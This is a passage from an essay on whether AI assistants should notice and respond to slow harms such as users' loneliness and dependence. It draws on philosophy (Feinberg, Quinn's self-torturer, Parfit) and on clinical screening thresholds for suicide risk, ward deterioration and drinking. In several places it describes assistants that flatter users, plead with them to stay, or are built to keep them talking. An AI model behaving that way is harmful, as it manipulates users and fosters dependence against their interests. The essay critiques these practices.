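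Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom, in which flattery and fostering isolation count as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful. This is sensible up to a point, but that wisdom has also included a good deal of pity for unmarried women of 36. Teresa's mother may share that pity, and a friend can tell Teresa to ignore it. When one model gives the same advice to hundreds of millions of people, nobody is there to offer a different view.

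### The cost of watching

Noticing a slow harm to a particular person requires keeping a record of her. Teresa's record would include her sister's invitation, the missed rehearsals and the job offer, all of which she mentioned for other reasons.

Li and colleagues call it privacy loss when a company collects, infers, keeps or reuses personal information beyond what the user understands or has authorised. Details that someone disclosed separately can reveal much more once a system combines them. They point out that the combined record could also help an assistant exploit a user's insecurities. For example, a system built to protect lonely people could produce a list of them that would be valuable to anyone with something to sell them.

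Most of the users being monitored would not benefit. If one user in a hundred is drifting into trouble, the company has to analyse the other ninety-nine to find her. Users might also behave differently if they knew about the monitoring. Many people confide in assistants because they expect no judgement, so someone who thinks the program is assessing her friendships may stop mentioning them.

Li and colleagues propose limiting the damage by collecting little, getting consent, deleting records early, controlling access and letting users review what the system remembers. These measures help, and the objection is weaker for users who have already turned on memory for convenience. If the assistant remembers that Teresa sings in a choir so that it can suggest songs, it needs no new data to ask her about choir. But a company that builds a profile of her social life to protect her, without asking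 her, has harmed her in one way to guard against another harm it isn't sure of. That seems a bad trade-off for slow harm. Even if she agrees, the company should collect no more than the question requires.

### The cost of withdrawing help

Some of the people most at risk of relying on an assistant, like those in Vecchione and colleagues' study who couldn't afford therapy, have the fewest other sources of help. If an assistant offers such a person less help, he may go without it rather than call a friend.

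Askell and Carlsmith insist for this reason that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. This is a good objection to refusals and time limits, but it hardly applies to an assistant that gives the same help with less flattery, or that mentions a free support group and continues the conversation.

### Does drifting count as choosing?

Mill allowed an exception that could cover slow harm. If a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and we can't warn him because he speaks only Japanese, we may stop him by force to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, soft paternalism requires us to let him, while hard paternalism sometimes permits us to stop him.

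The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the soft version. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) summarises it as the view that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when it must step in temporarily to find out whether it is. Feinberg was writing about the law, and a later paper, *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that he regarded preventing insufficiently voluntary self-harm as always a good reason for a criminal prohibition. An assistant can't imprison anyone, so its milder interventions should need less justification than a criminal prohibition does. But Feinberg's question of whether the person chose the harm still applies to Teresa.

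She chose each part of it, knowing she was skipping choir and why, and nobody forced or deceived her. But she never chose a year in which she would see almost no one outside work, because the possibility never came up. Suppose Mill's bridge is sound where the man steps onto it and rotten at the far end. If he doesn't know about the rot, he can take every step voluntarily without having chosen to cross a rotten bridge.

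People drift into most of what matters to them, so drift alone is not a reason to intervene. Few people at 22 choose the career they will have at 50, but that doesn't make every career involuntary. Drift is a reason to intervene only if the person lacks a fact that she would care about and that someone could tell her. The reason is stronger if the assistant has been influencing her. If she has stayed home partly because the assistant praised her for it, her choice is less fully her own.

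So gradual drift is voluntary enough that nobody should override it, but mentioning it is still acceptable because it isn't fully voluntary. On Feinberg's view, an assistant may give Teresa information or point out a flaw in her reasoning, and must then respect what she decides. It can therefore name the pattern, perhaps once, and again if something important changes. If it brought up choir every Thursday, it would be trying to change her choice rather than find out whether she had made one.

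The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, on Arneson's reading, concluded that restrictions may be justified if they increase a person's ability to lead a rationally ordered life. Even Mill wouldn't let people sell themselves into slavery, essentially because they would lose the freedom to make later choices. If an assistant destroyed people's capacity to decide, this argument would support strict limits on its use, even against a user's wishes. The evidence so far shows nothing like that in ordinary use.

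### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer*, a 1990 paper on rational choice by the philosopher Warren Quinn, suggests that someone can go badly wrong without making any single bad decision.

A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0, which is off, to 1,000. The steps are so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes, and then the dial goes back to where it was. He can then leave it there or advance it by one for $10,000. He can never lower the setting after that.

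In the first week he compares settings 0 and 1. They feel the same, and setting 1 comes with $10,000, so he advances. He has the same good reason to advance from 1 to 2 in the second week, and again every week after that. If he always acts on it, after about nineteen years he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give all of it back to return to setting 0, even though he preferred each setting to the one before.

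Quinn thought most of us resemble the self-torturer. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he mentioned eating, smoking and a possible connection "between pleasurable moments of idleness and wasted lives". White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes a doughnut shop on his way to the train. One more doughnut would never make a noticeable difference to his health, no matter how many he has already eaten.

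Some philosophers reply that one of the steps must be a mistake. Chappell (2011), in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argues that if settings 0 and 1000 feel different, some neighbouring settings must differ too, even if the man can't tell. At some point the hidden extra pain outweighs the money. The man faces ordinary uncertainty about where that point is, and he should make his best guess and stop there. A commenter on Chappell's post objected that Quinn's man cares only about differences he could detect, so this answer addresses a different problem.

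Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares the self-torturer puzzle to the paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap. He models a precise version in which each setting adds 5 units of benefit from money while the total pain grows by about a third. In this model the self-torturer does best to stop at setting 10, and by setting 16 he is worse off than if he had never started. In real life the boundary between good and bad steps is blurred, but that doesn't make every step good.

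Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that such replies can cover every case. Suppose each cigarette does no lasting damage unless it happens to trigger a mutation, and each has the same tiny chance of doing so. Then the risk and the pleasure are identical every time, so the next cigarette is never a worse choice than the last. For a smoker with stable preferences, standard theory seems to allow only two rational policies, always smoking or never smoking. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a whole pattern of choices can be at fault even when no single choice is. The self-torturer wants a reasonably comfortable life, and no single step rules that out, but he fails to get it if he never stops. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that advancing is always the optimal choice but denies that it is always what the self-torturer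 ought to do.

The standard advice is to decide in advance where to stop and stick to it. White thinks this is good practical advice but a poor explanation, because it doesn't cover someone who never made a plan and ends up in agony. He proposes judging the man's choices by a plan that would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not the man adopted one.

Teresa never made a plan either. Each evening the assistant saves her some effort and only slightly reduces the time she spends with other people. Her situation is better than the self-torturer's in that she can turn back, though she can't recover the lost promotion. But it is also harder to judge, because she can't experience next year's loneliness in advance, whereas he can try the high settings every week.

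Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a variant closer to Teresa's case. An amnesiac self-torturer faces the same choices but forgets the earlier ones, believes that his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect further offers. He seems rational at every step, yet he ends up in the same agony. Teresa remembers her earlier choices but hasn't considered their combined effect, and she could easily blame her loneliness on her friend's move. If someone tells her about the pattern, she is no longer like the amnesiac and can decide where she wants to stop. An assistant without memory of earlier conversations can't tell her, because it is in the amnesiac's position too.

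The puzzle therefore supports telling people how their choices are adding up, but it doesn't show that the assistant should choose the stopping point. If philosophers can't agree on which step is the mistake, an assistant is unlikely to identify it from a single message about a meal.

### Effects too small to notice

Quinn's puzzle is about the person who makes the choices. The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote about the people who affect her, and asked whether an act can be wrong when no one could notice its effect.

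The New Statesman (2025) retells one of Parfit's examples. A thousand torturers each have one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end each victim is in severe pain. In Parfit's better-known version, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer adds an imperceptible amount to the pain of every victim. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone perceptibly worse off.

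Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, concludes that people whose acts together cause serious harm can each act very wrongly, even if no single act does noticeable harm. He argues that a person should ask both whether their own act will harm people and whether it is one of a set of acts that together will. In his everyday example, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. Nobody would complain about two seconds, but together they lose more than half an hour, far more than he saves.

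Both torture examples have counterparts in AI assistants. An assistant that talks to one user for six months resembles the torturer with a single victim, at least in how the harm adds up. The company can't excuse the total by pointing out how small each part was, because its product caused every part. When a company makes its model slightly too warm for everybody, the effect resembles that of the traffic, because each user's loss is too small to complain about.

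Critics have questioned Parfit's arguments, and so did Parfit himself. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but finds Parfit's three main arguments highly questionable. One of them relies on the idea that a pain can lessen by an amount too small for anyone to notice, and it is fair to wonder whether an unnoticeable pain is a pain. Parfit believed that it was, but he also observed that the problem disappears if the effects are trivial rather than imperceptible. Most of the effects at issue here are trivial. Teresa, for example, could notice a missed rehearsal but wouldn't think it mattered.

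Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the claim that we sometimes need to appeal to what a group does together. He now thought the effects of each single act were enough. He imagined a torturer's nephew who visits on a holiday, when nobody else is at work, and presses the button once for fun. The machines are already half primed, and the uncle says lightning did it. Parfit thought it made no moral difference whether lightning or other torturers had primed them. The nephew adds the same pain either way, and is wrong to do so.

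If that is right, a company can't excuse itself by pointing to the other causes of a user's loneliness. Much of Teresa's loneliness may come from losing her closest friend, but the assistant's share still counts, if it has one. Parfit's water cart shows why that condition matters. People pour pints of water into a cart that will go to thirsty men in the desert. Each pint helps a little until the cart is full, and after that any extra pint spills. If Teresa would have been exactly as lonely without the assistant, it added nothing to her loneliness, just as a spilled pint adds nothing to the water the men receive.

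An important difference from the torture case is that a torturer's switch does only harm, while most of the assistant's replies to Teresa did her some good. Small benefits add up too. Parfit's argument shows that an effect can't be dismissed just because it is small, but someone still has to work out whether the total is good or bad.

### Rescue and contribution

A man drinks too much at the same bar every night. A stranger there has no particular duty to intervene unless the man collapses. The barman, however, shouldn't keep refilling the man's glass unasked just because drunk customers spend more, though he needn't lecture him about his marriage.

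A stranger would have a duty to rescue, meaning to help someone in trouble whoever caused it. This duty is strongest when the danger is great and immediate and the help is easy to give, so it fits acute harm well. It is weak for slow harm, where the danger is uncertain, the remedy is unclear and the person may not want help. A barman has a duty not to contribute to harm, which applies even when there is no emergency. It concerns his own conduct, so he can fulfil it without correcting how anyone lives.

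An assistant that flatters users or fosters dependence is in the barman's position. It owes its users a change in its own behaviour, and most objections to interference don't apply to that change. The company can stop training the model to flatter without monitoring users to find out who is lonely or deciding how people should live. The change doesn't override anyone's choice either, because users have no right to a program that tries to keep them talking.

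Users attached to a warm assistant may still miss it, as Soulmate's users did. But warmth did not improve emotional health in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so a somewhat cooler default would probably do little harm on average. A company that has already encouraged the attachment should make the change gradually and tell users about it.

It isn't always easy to say what counts as contributing. If everyday questions to an assistant replace questions to relatives, as Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests, even a good recipe contributes to loneliness. The assistant should still give good recipes, but it shouldn't do things that prolong or deepen someone's reliance without helping with what she came for, such as pleading with her to stay or agreeing with whatever she believes. Li and colleagues note that a harmful trajectory can develop while both the user and the system pursue apparently reasonable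 goals. When the harm comes from the assistant's honest help, the assistant has done nothing wrong. It may tell her what it has noticed, but it has little reason to do more.

### Testing reflective endorsement

Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. The test is appealing largely because its standard comes from the user, which addresses the worry about imposing one picture of a good life. But the assistant can't observe what a user would think after reflection she hasn't done, so it has to guess or ask. The answer also depends on what she reflects on. Teresa would probably endorse every one of her conversations and might still be dismayed by the year as a whole. Similarly, the self-torturer would endorse each turn of the dial. The test can detect slow harm only if the user considers the whole pattern.

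Three cases show how well it works.

**A user who never wants to learn to code.** A florist asks for a script to sort her orders, and then for another script every week. She doesn't want to learn to write them herself. She would endorse this reliance now and presumably in ten years, so the assistant should write the scripts without adding a tutorial. But she may not know what she is relying on. If a script handles payments and she can't tell when it goes wrong, the assistant should tell her about that risk. She may still not want to learn, and the assistant should respect that choice.

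**A student who asked to learn.** In September a student tells the assistant that he wants to understand statistics and asks it to make him do the work. One night in November, with a deadline at midnight, he asks for the answer. The test doesn't automatically favour his earlier request, because on reflection he might well endorse getting help on one desperate night. He almost certainly wouldn't endorse getting the answer every week until the exam. This is the self-torturer's problem again, except that the student made a plan and told the assistant about it. The assistant can remind him of the plan and offer a hint without enforcing anyone's values but his. If he still wants the answer, it can give it to him. If he asks again the following week, it has good reason to ask whether the plan has changed.

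A lonely man of 58 prefers the assistant's company to other people's. He says he has tried clubs and dating and found them exhausting. He talks to the assistant every evening, calls it the best company he has had in years, and says he endorses this when asked. His answer deserves a good deal of weight, but months of agreeable conversation may have helped to produce it. His opinions from before he started wouldn't be a much better guide, since loneliness and a few bad evenings had shaped them too, so there may be no neutral view of his to consult.

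If a man prefers the assistant's company to other people's, the assistant can still check whether that preference depends on a mistake. For example, he may wrongly believe that his brother doesn't want to hear from him. The assistant can ask about that, and whether he would like more people in his life if meeting them were easier. If he would, he is settling for the assistant as the best company available, and he might welcome help finding better. If he has thought about it and would still rather stay in, the assistant should keep him company without nagging.

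The test is more useful in this case if he applies it to the assistant's methods as well as to his own habits. Suppose the assistant ends every reply with a question because the company found that questions keep people talking. He may endorse the conversations but object to this practice once he learns the reason for it, so his endorsement doesn't cover the practice until somebody tells him.

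## How do clinicians set thresholds for emergencies and for gradual decline?

For both emergencies and gradual decline, clinicians take a measurement, compare it with a threshold and follow a set procedure based on the result. These measurements predict individual patients' outcomes poorly, especially suicide. They are still useful when a high score leads to a mild response, such as a nurse checking on the patient or a therapist asking a question, but much less useful for deciding whom to detain or send home.

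### Asking about suicide

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is a list of plain questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Three American universities developed it for a 2007 study of depressed adolescents. According to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, people with no mental health training can ask the questions in a few minutes.

The short version of the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* has six questions. Everyone answers the first two and the last, and people who have thought about killing themselves also answer the three in between. The last question to which someone answers yes determines the response. The table gives the responses from the scale's primary care and outpatient versions.

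| Last "yes" | Primary care | Outpatient clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wishes to be dead | Referral to mental health services | Referral |
| 2. Has thought about killing themselves | Referral | Referral |
| 3. Has thought about how | Consultation with a psychiatric nurse or social worker; consider safety precautions | Referral |
| 4. Has some intention of acting | Consultation and safety precautions | Consultation and safety precautions |
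| 5. Has a plan | Consultation and safety precautions | Consultation and safety precautions |
| 6. Has attempted or prepared, over three months ago | Consultation; consider safety precautions | Referral |
| 6. Has attempted or prepared, in the past three months | Consultation and safety precautions | Consultation and safety precautions |

The same answer to the third question on the Columbia suicide risk scale leads to a consultation in one setting and a referral in another. The Columbia Lighthouse Project leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds for acting on the answers.

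Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, followed 18,684 patients who were asked the scale's screening questions when they arrived at Stockholm's psychiatric emergency department. Thirteen died by suicide within a week and 107 within a year. For the questions about suicidal thoughts, the best cut-off was a yes to the third. It identified 56.5 per cent of those who died by suicide within a week, but it also flagged about a quarter of everyone else. Of the 3,776 patients recorded above the cut-off, seven died by suicide within a week, or about one in 540.

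That figure may make the questions look worse than they are. Staff admitted about half of those 3,776 patients to hospital, and if admission saved some of them, some correct warnings were counted as false positives. Bjureberg and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest total when they added the share of suicides caught to the share of other patients cleared. Because so few patients died, this method gives one missed suicide in the first week the weight of more than a thousand needless alarms. A hospital that weighed the two mistakes differently might choose another cut-off.

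Staff didn't always follow the risk level indicated by patients' answers. They immediately admitted 28 per cent of the patients whose answers put them at low risk, and didn't admit about half of those at high risk.

### Why suicide is hard to predict

*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2018) pooled 70 studies of scales and biological tests that sort patients into high and low risk. Of the patients rated high risk, 5.5 per cent later died by suicide. For self-harm the figure was 26.3 per cent across all the studies and 16.1 per cent in the better ones. About the same share of patients treated in hospital for self-harm harm themselves again within a year, whatever their rating.

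The main difficulty in predicting suicide is its low base rate. Carter and colleagues repeat a calculation that the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny published in 1983. Suppose that 500 in every 100,000 psychiatric patients die by suicide in a year, and that a test flags 99 per cent of them and clears 99 per cent of the others. It flags 495 of the patients who will die and 995 of the 99,500 who won't, so two out of three warnings are false. No real test comes close to that accuracy. With a more realistic test, which flags half of those who will die and clears 90 per cent of the rest, only about 2 per cent of the warnings are correct.

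Machine learning, in which a program finds its own patterns in health records, has not predicted suicide and self-harm any better than the older scales. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of 53 studies covering 35 million records. About 6 per cent of the people flagged for suicide died by it, and the algorithms missed more than half of all the people who died by suicide. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, an algorithm that matched the best average results in the review would be correct for about one in every thousand people it flagged. An assistant that screened all its users would face a suicide rate closer to the general population's than to a psychiatric ward's.

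A low score is not very reassuring either. *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior* points out that most suicides occur among patients rated low risk, because that group is so much larger. The University of Nottingham cites a British inquiry into suicides between 2009 and 2019, in which 46 per cent of the people who died had been in contact with mental health services in the week before death. Staff had rated 80 per cent of those people low risk.

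The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, tells clinicians in *Self-harm* (2022) not to use scales, or grades such as low, medium and high, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. Clinicians should instead find out what the patient needs, including what has made things worse, what could change, what is coming up and what protects them.

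Several of NICE's thresholds for referring patients who self-harm depend on a trend. It advises family doctors to make referral a priority if the patient's distress is rising, high or sustained, if the self-harm is becoming more frequent or more serious, if the patient asks for more help, or if the doctor is concerned.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that the evidence review behind this advice contained only two studies. Both compared how well different professionals judged risk, and the committee otherwise relied mainly on its own experience. The committee feared that hospitals would use low scores to turn people away. Seyedsalehi and Fazel agree that this could happen, but note that clinicians also turn people away without scores, and nobody has tested which is worse. They also object that NHS England extended the advice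 to all mental health patients in 2025 without a new review. An American guideline for military veterans, by contrast, supports screening with validated tools but doesn't take a position on whether prediction models reduce suicide.

Their criticism of the process seems fair. But the reviews by Carter, Spittal and their colleagues supply much of the evidence on accuracy that NICE's review lacked, and support its position on rationing care. Both sides have some stake in the answer. Fazel helped develop several prediction tools, and Nav Kapur, a co-author of both reviews, chaired an earlier NICE guideline on self-harm.

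The Columbia questions are easier to defend as a way to start a conversation. If a man says he has a plan and means to carry it out, he needs help tonight, whatever his chance of dying within the year. A nurse can respond to what he said without predicting anything, and so can an assistant that gives him a crisis number.

### Detaining patients and warning others

How accurate a warning must be depends on what clinicians would do in response. Carter and colleagues argue that involuntary admission would need a very high positive predictive value because it is intrusive, expensive and of unclear benefit. A lower value could justify a brief treatment in the community, because it is unlikely to harm people who don't need it.

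Involuntary admission depends on a legal test rather than a score. In England, section 2 of the Mental Health Act 1983 allows a hospital to detain someone for assessment for up to 28 days. Two doctors must agree that the person's mental disorder is serious enough to warrant detention and that detention is justified for the person's own health or safety or to protect others. The Mental Health Act 2025 changes this test to require a risk of serious harm. Clinicians must also consider how likely the harm is and how soon it would occur, which makes the speed of a harm an explicit part of the threshold.

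American states generally allow involuntary psychiatric holds only when people are a danger to themselves or others, though many also cover people who can no longer look after themselves. California allows a hold of up to 72 hours for someone who is "gravely disabled" by a mental disorder, which traditionally meant unable to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter, though the state has since widened the definition. A person can become gravely disabled gradually, so the law covers some slow decline, but only once it threatens survival. The US Supreme Court held in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975) that a state can't confine someone who isn't dangerous and can live safely in freedom, alone or with help from family and friends.

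Four years later, in *Addington v. Texas*, the Court considered how strong the evidence must be. It rejected the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", because wrongly confining a patient harms the patient far more than failing to confine one harms the state. It also rejected the criminal standard, because psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain to meet it. It settled on "clear and convincing" evidence, which lies between the two.

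Therapists may also have a duty to people they have never met. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, and they held him briefly before letting him go. About two months later he killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody had warned her or her parents. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger to that person. Reasonable care may mean warning the potential victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

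California later narrowed a therapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can apply that test without predicting what the patient will do, just as a nurse can respond to a stated plan. Other states have different rules, and some permit a warning but don't require one.

A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists, who would then be less able to prevent violence. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5 per cent. His comparison can't rule out other causes, but the effect the judge feared is plausible, and it would apply equally to a chatbot that people knew might report them.

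### Deterioration over hours

Patients on hospital wards often get worse over several hours before anyone notices. British hospitals watch for this with the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2). A nurse takes six routine measurements, scores each from zero to three by how far it is from normal, and adds two points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The table gives the usual scale from the Royal College of Physicians (2017).

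| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
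| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out responses that escalate with a patient's score, starting with more frequent monitoring. At a score of 0, nurses repeat the measurements at least every twelve hours. At 1 to 4, they repeat them at least every four to six hours, and a registered nurse decides whether to do more. At 5, measurements become hourly and a clinician trained in acute illness urgently assesses the patient. At 7, a team with critical care skills comes at once and monitoring becomes continuous.

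In an invented example, a man of 70 has a chest infection. At eight in the morning everything is normal except his oxygen saturation of 95 per cent, so he scores 1. At noon he scores 3, with 1 point each for a saturation of 94, a pulse of 94 and a temperature of 38.3. At four o'clock he is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points), with a saturation of 94 (1), a blood pressure of 108 (1), a pulse of 104 (1) and a temperature of 38.4 (1). He now scores 6, so the nurse calls for an urgent assessment. Because he has an infection, the team must also consider sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to it.

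An hour later he is on oxygen (2 points), which has raised his saturation to 95 (1). His breathing rate is 24 (2), his blood pressure 98 (2), his pulse 112 (2) and his temperature 38.6 (1). His total score is 10, well above the emergency threshold, though no single measurement has scored the maximum. The Royal College of Physicians notes that a patient could reach 12 this way and be in great danger. This is its main objection to systems that respond only to one extreme value.

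The Royal College of Physicians chose the thresholds partly by considering how many alerts staff could handle. An early test on nearly 200,000 sets of measurements from about 35,000 admissions suggested that about 5 per cent of patients in a typical acute admissions area would score 5 or more, which a response team could manage. The first version of the score also called for an urgent response to any single measurement scoring 3. A later analysis found that this rule increased the workload by 40 per cent and detected only 3 per cent more of the bad outcomes, so the second version calls for a less urgent response.

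Most patients who reach the NEWS2 threshold of 5 survive. In a study of 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 11.3 per cent of those who first scored 5 or 6 died within thirty days, compared with 5.5 per cent of those who scored 0 to 4. As a predictor of death, a score of 5 isn't vastly better than the suicide scales. That isn't a reason to abandon NEWS2, because a clinician called to a patient with a high score can quickly find out whether the alarm was justified and, if it was, can often treat the patient.

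The Royal College of Physicians insists that the score supports clinical judgement and doesn't replace it. A nurse who is worried about a patient with a low score must still call someone more senior. The system works only if trained staff can respond at any hour.

### Deterioration over weeks

Psychotherapy can fail gradually. *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* cites an analysis of more than 6,000 patients in ordinary services, in which 56 per cent showed no reliable change and another 8 per cent got reliably worse. Therapists are poor at noticing when treatment is failing. In 2005, Hannan, Lambert and colleagues asked therapists to predict which of 550 clients would end treatment worse off. The therapists named three clients, only one of whom was among the 40 who got worse.

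Routine outcome monitoring is meant to catch these patients. The patient fills in a short questionnaire about symptoms before each session or every few sessions. Software compares the scores with an expected recovery curve, based on the typical course of earlier patients with a similar starting score. If the patient's score is much worse than expected, the software alerts the therapist that the patient is "not on track".

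Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients who start at 80 on a distress questionnaire usually improve to about 65 by the sixth session, and only one in ten is still above 78. A patient who started at 80 and scores 81 in the sixth session would trigger an alert because most similar patients have improved by then and she hasn't. Her score has barely changed, and neither she nor her therapist may have noticed anything wrong.

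According to *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, an alert prompts the therapist to look for causes, such as a poor working relationship or a recent loss of social support, and to adjust the treatment. The alert itself doesn't identify the cause.

Alerts to therapists have real but modest benefits. In 2018 Delgadillo and colleagues reported a trial with 77 therapists and 2,233 patients in English health service clinics. Among patients who were not on track, those whose therapists received alerts ended treatment less depressed, by about one point on a 27-point scale, or 0.23 standard deviations. A Cochrane review by Kendrick and colleagues (2016) found no clear benefit across 17 trials for patients in general, though patients who were off track seemed to gain about 0.2 standard deviations. This is roughly what one would expect, since an alert can only help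 patients who trigger one.

*Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, a trial protocol, summarises other pooled results. It reports that the overall effects are small to medium and that feedback reduces the odds of dropping out, but warns that many of the studies were small or poorly designed. Some therapists may also have ignored the feedback, in which case the trials understate its potential effect.

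### Risk over years

Heavy drinking can do damage for years without prompting a visit to a doctor. The World Health Organization's Alcohol Use Disorders Identification Test (AUDIT) has ten questions about how much a person drinks, signs of dependence, and harm already done. Each question scores up to 4 points, for a maximum of 40. Its manual recommends general information for people who score below 8 and simple advice for those who score from 8 to 15. From 16 to 19 it adds brief counselling and continued monitoring, and at 20 or above it recommends referral to a specialist.

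A woman who drinks on most nights scores 4 on the questionnaire. She scores another 1 if she usually has three or four drinks, and another 3 if she has six or more once a week. Her total is then 8, the threshold for advice. Because the score is based on her own answers about her drinking habits, she can reach that threshold without a single bad night that anyone would remember.

Brief advice typically takes a few minutes. A doctor or nurse tells the patient how her drinking compares with recommended limits, explains the risks and discusses how she might cut down, often in a style borrowed from motivational interviewing. A Cochrane review by Kaner and colleagues (2018) pooled 34 trials with about 15,000 participants. After a year, people who had received a brief intervention drank about 20 grams of alcohol a week less, roughly a pint of ordinary beer, than those who had received little or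 no intervention. Longer counselling had little additional effect.

Kaner and colleagues (2013) studied 756 patients in English general practices whose drinking was risky. All of them were told their screening result and given a leaflet. Some also received five minutes of advice, and others received the advice and an offer of twenty minutes of counselling. Six months later, the groups did not differ significantly in how many patients had dropped below the AUDIT threshold. Since every patient got the result and the leaflet, the trial can't show whether these were enough or whether nothing made much difference.

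Drinking one pint less a week is a small benefit for one patient, but the intervention is cheap enough for a health service to offer it to millions of people. Doctors can also accept many false positives, because advising someone who doesn't need it takes only five minutes.

### What an assistant lacks

Someone might build a similar cumulative score for an assistant's users, but clinicians start with several advantages that an assistant doesn't have.

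One difference is consent. A therapy patient fills in a questionnaire about her distress because she wants treatment for it, and she knows who will read it. NICE tells clinicians to seek a patient's consent before contacting her family, and to accept that she may see things differently. Teresa did not agree to anything similar when she mentioned choir.

Clinicians also have a baseline. NEWS2 uses known healthy ranges, though even those don't suit everyone. Some people with chronic lung disease normally have low oxygen levels, and the first version scored them as dangerously ill even when their oxygen was at the right level for them. Staff might then give them too much oxygen, which can be dangerous. The Royal College of Physicians added a second oxygen scale for these patients, which staff may use only after a blood test has confirmed the condition. Similarly, a solitary user could look isolated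 to an assistant when her habits haven't changed. No one has established how often a contented person mentions her friends to a chatbot, or how quickly those mentions normally decline.

A nurse can examine the patient. If the oxygen reading looks wrong, she can move the sensor to another finger, and she can see when a man who says he's fine is struggling for breath. An assistant generally has only the user's words. It can ask a direct question, as a doctor does with the AUDIT alcohol questionnaire, but asking one in the middle of a conversation about, say, delivery schedules is already an intervention.

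Clinicians owe their patients a duty of care, which training, professional standards and courts define. *Tarasoff* depended on the relationship between therapist and patient, and on what a competent therapist should have recognised. No profession has set such standards for assistants, and OpenAI disputes in court that it had a duty to warn anyone about the Florida State University gunman. NICE's advice for people outside health care, such as teachers, may be a better model. They should treat a person who has self-harmed with respect, call for medical help if needed, seek advice from a health professional and make sure the person knows where to find support, but they don't assess the risk themselves.

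Above all, clinicians have somewhere to send the patient. They can call a critical care team after a high NEWS2 score, or refer the patient to a mental health worker after the Columbia questions or an alcohol specialist after AUDIT. Fewer services exist for someone in Teresa's position, though in England a family doctor can refer a lonely patient to a link worker, who helps people find local groups and activities. An assistant could tell her about this and help her book the appointment. But a clinic can follow up if a patient doesn't attend, while the assistant would know Teresa hadn't gone only if she mentioned it.

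## What can be learned from harm reduction and gambling rules?

Health workers who practise harm reduction have decades of experience helping people who don't intend to stop a risky behaviour. Needle exchange, the best-known form of harm reduction, has fairly good evidence behind it. Gambling companies in Britain must watch their own customers for slow harm while earning money from the behaviour that causes it. Most of the tools gambling companies use to reduce harm have small effects, or none that researchers can detect.

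### Helping people who carry on

The National Harm Reduction Coalition, an American advocacy group, accepts that drug use is part of the world and tries to limit the damage instead of condemning the user. Harm reduction workers help people whether or not they quit. They try to make continued use less dangerous, keep in contact with the person and avoid coercion. They count any improvement as progress, such as when someone who still injects heroin stops sharing needles.

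HIV and hepatitis C spread through blood left in used syringes. In 1984 a drug users' union in Amsterdam began handing out clean syringes in response to hepatitis B. At a typical exchange today, a visitor drops off used needles and takes free sterile ones. Staff may offer to test for HIV, dress a wound or arrange drug treatment, but the visitor can refuse all of it and still come back.

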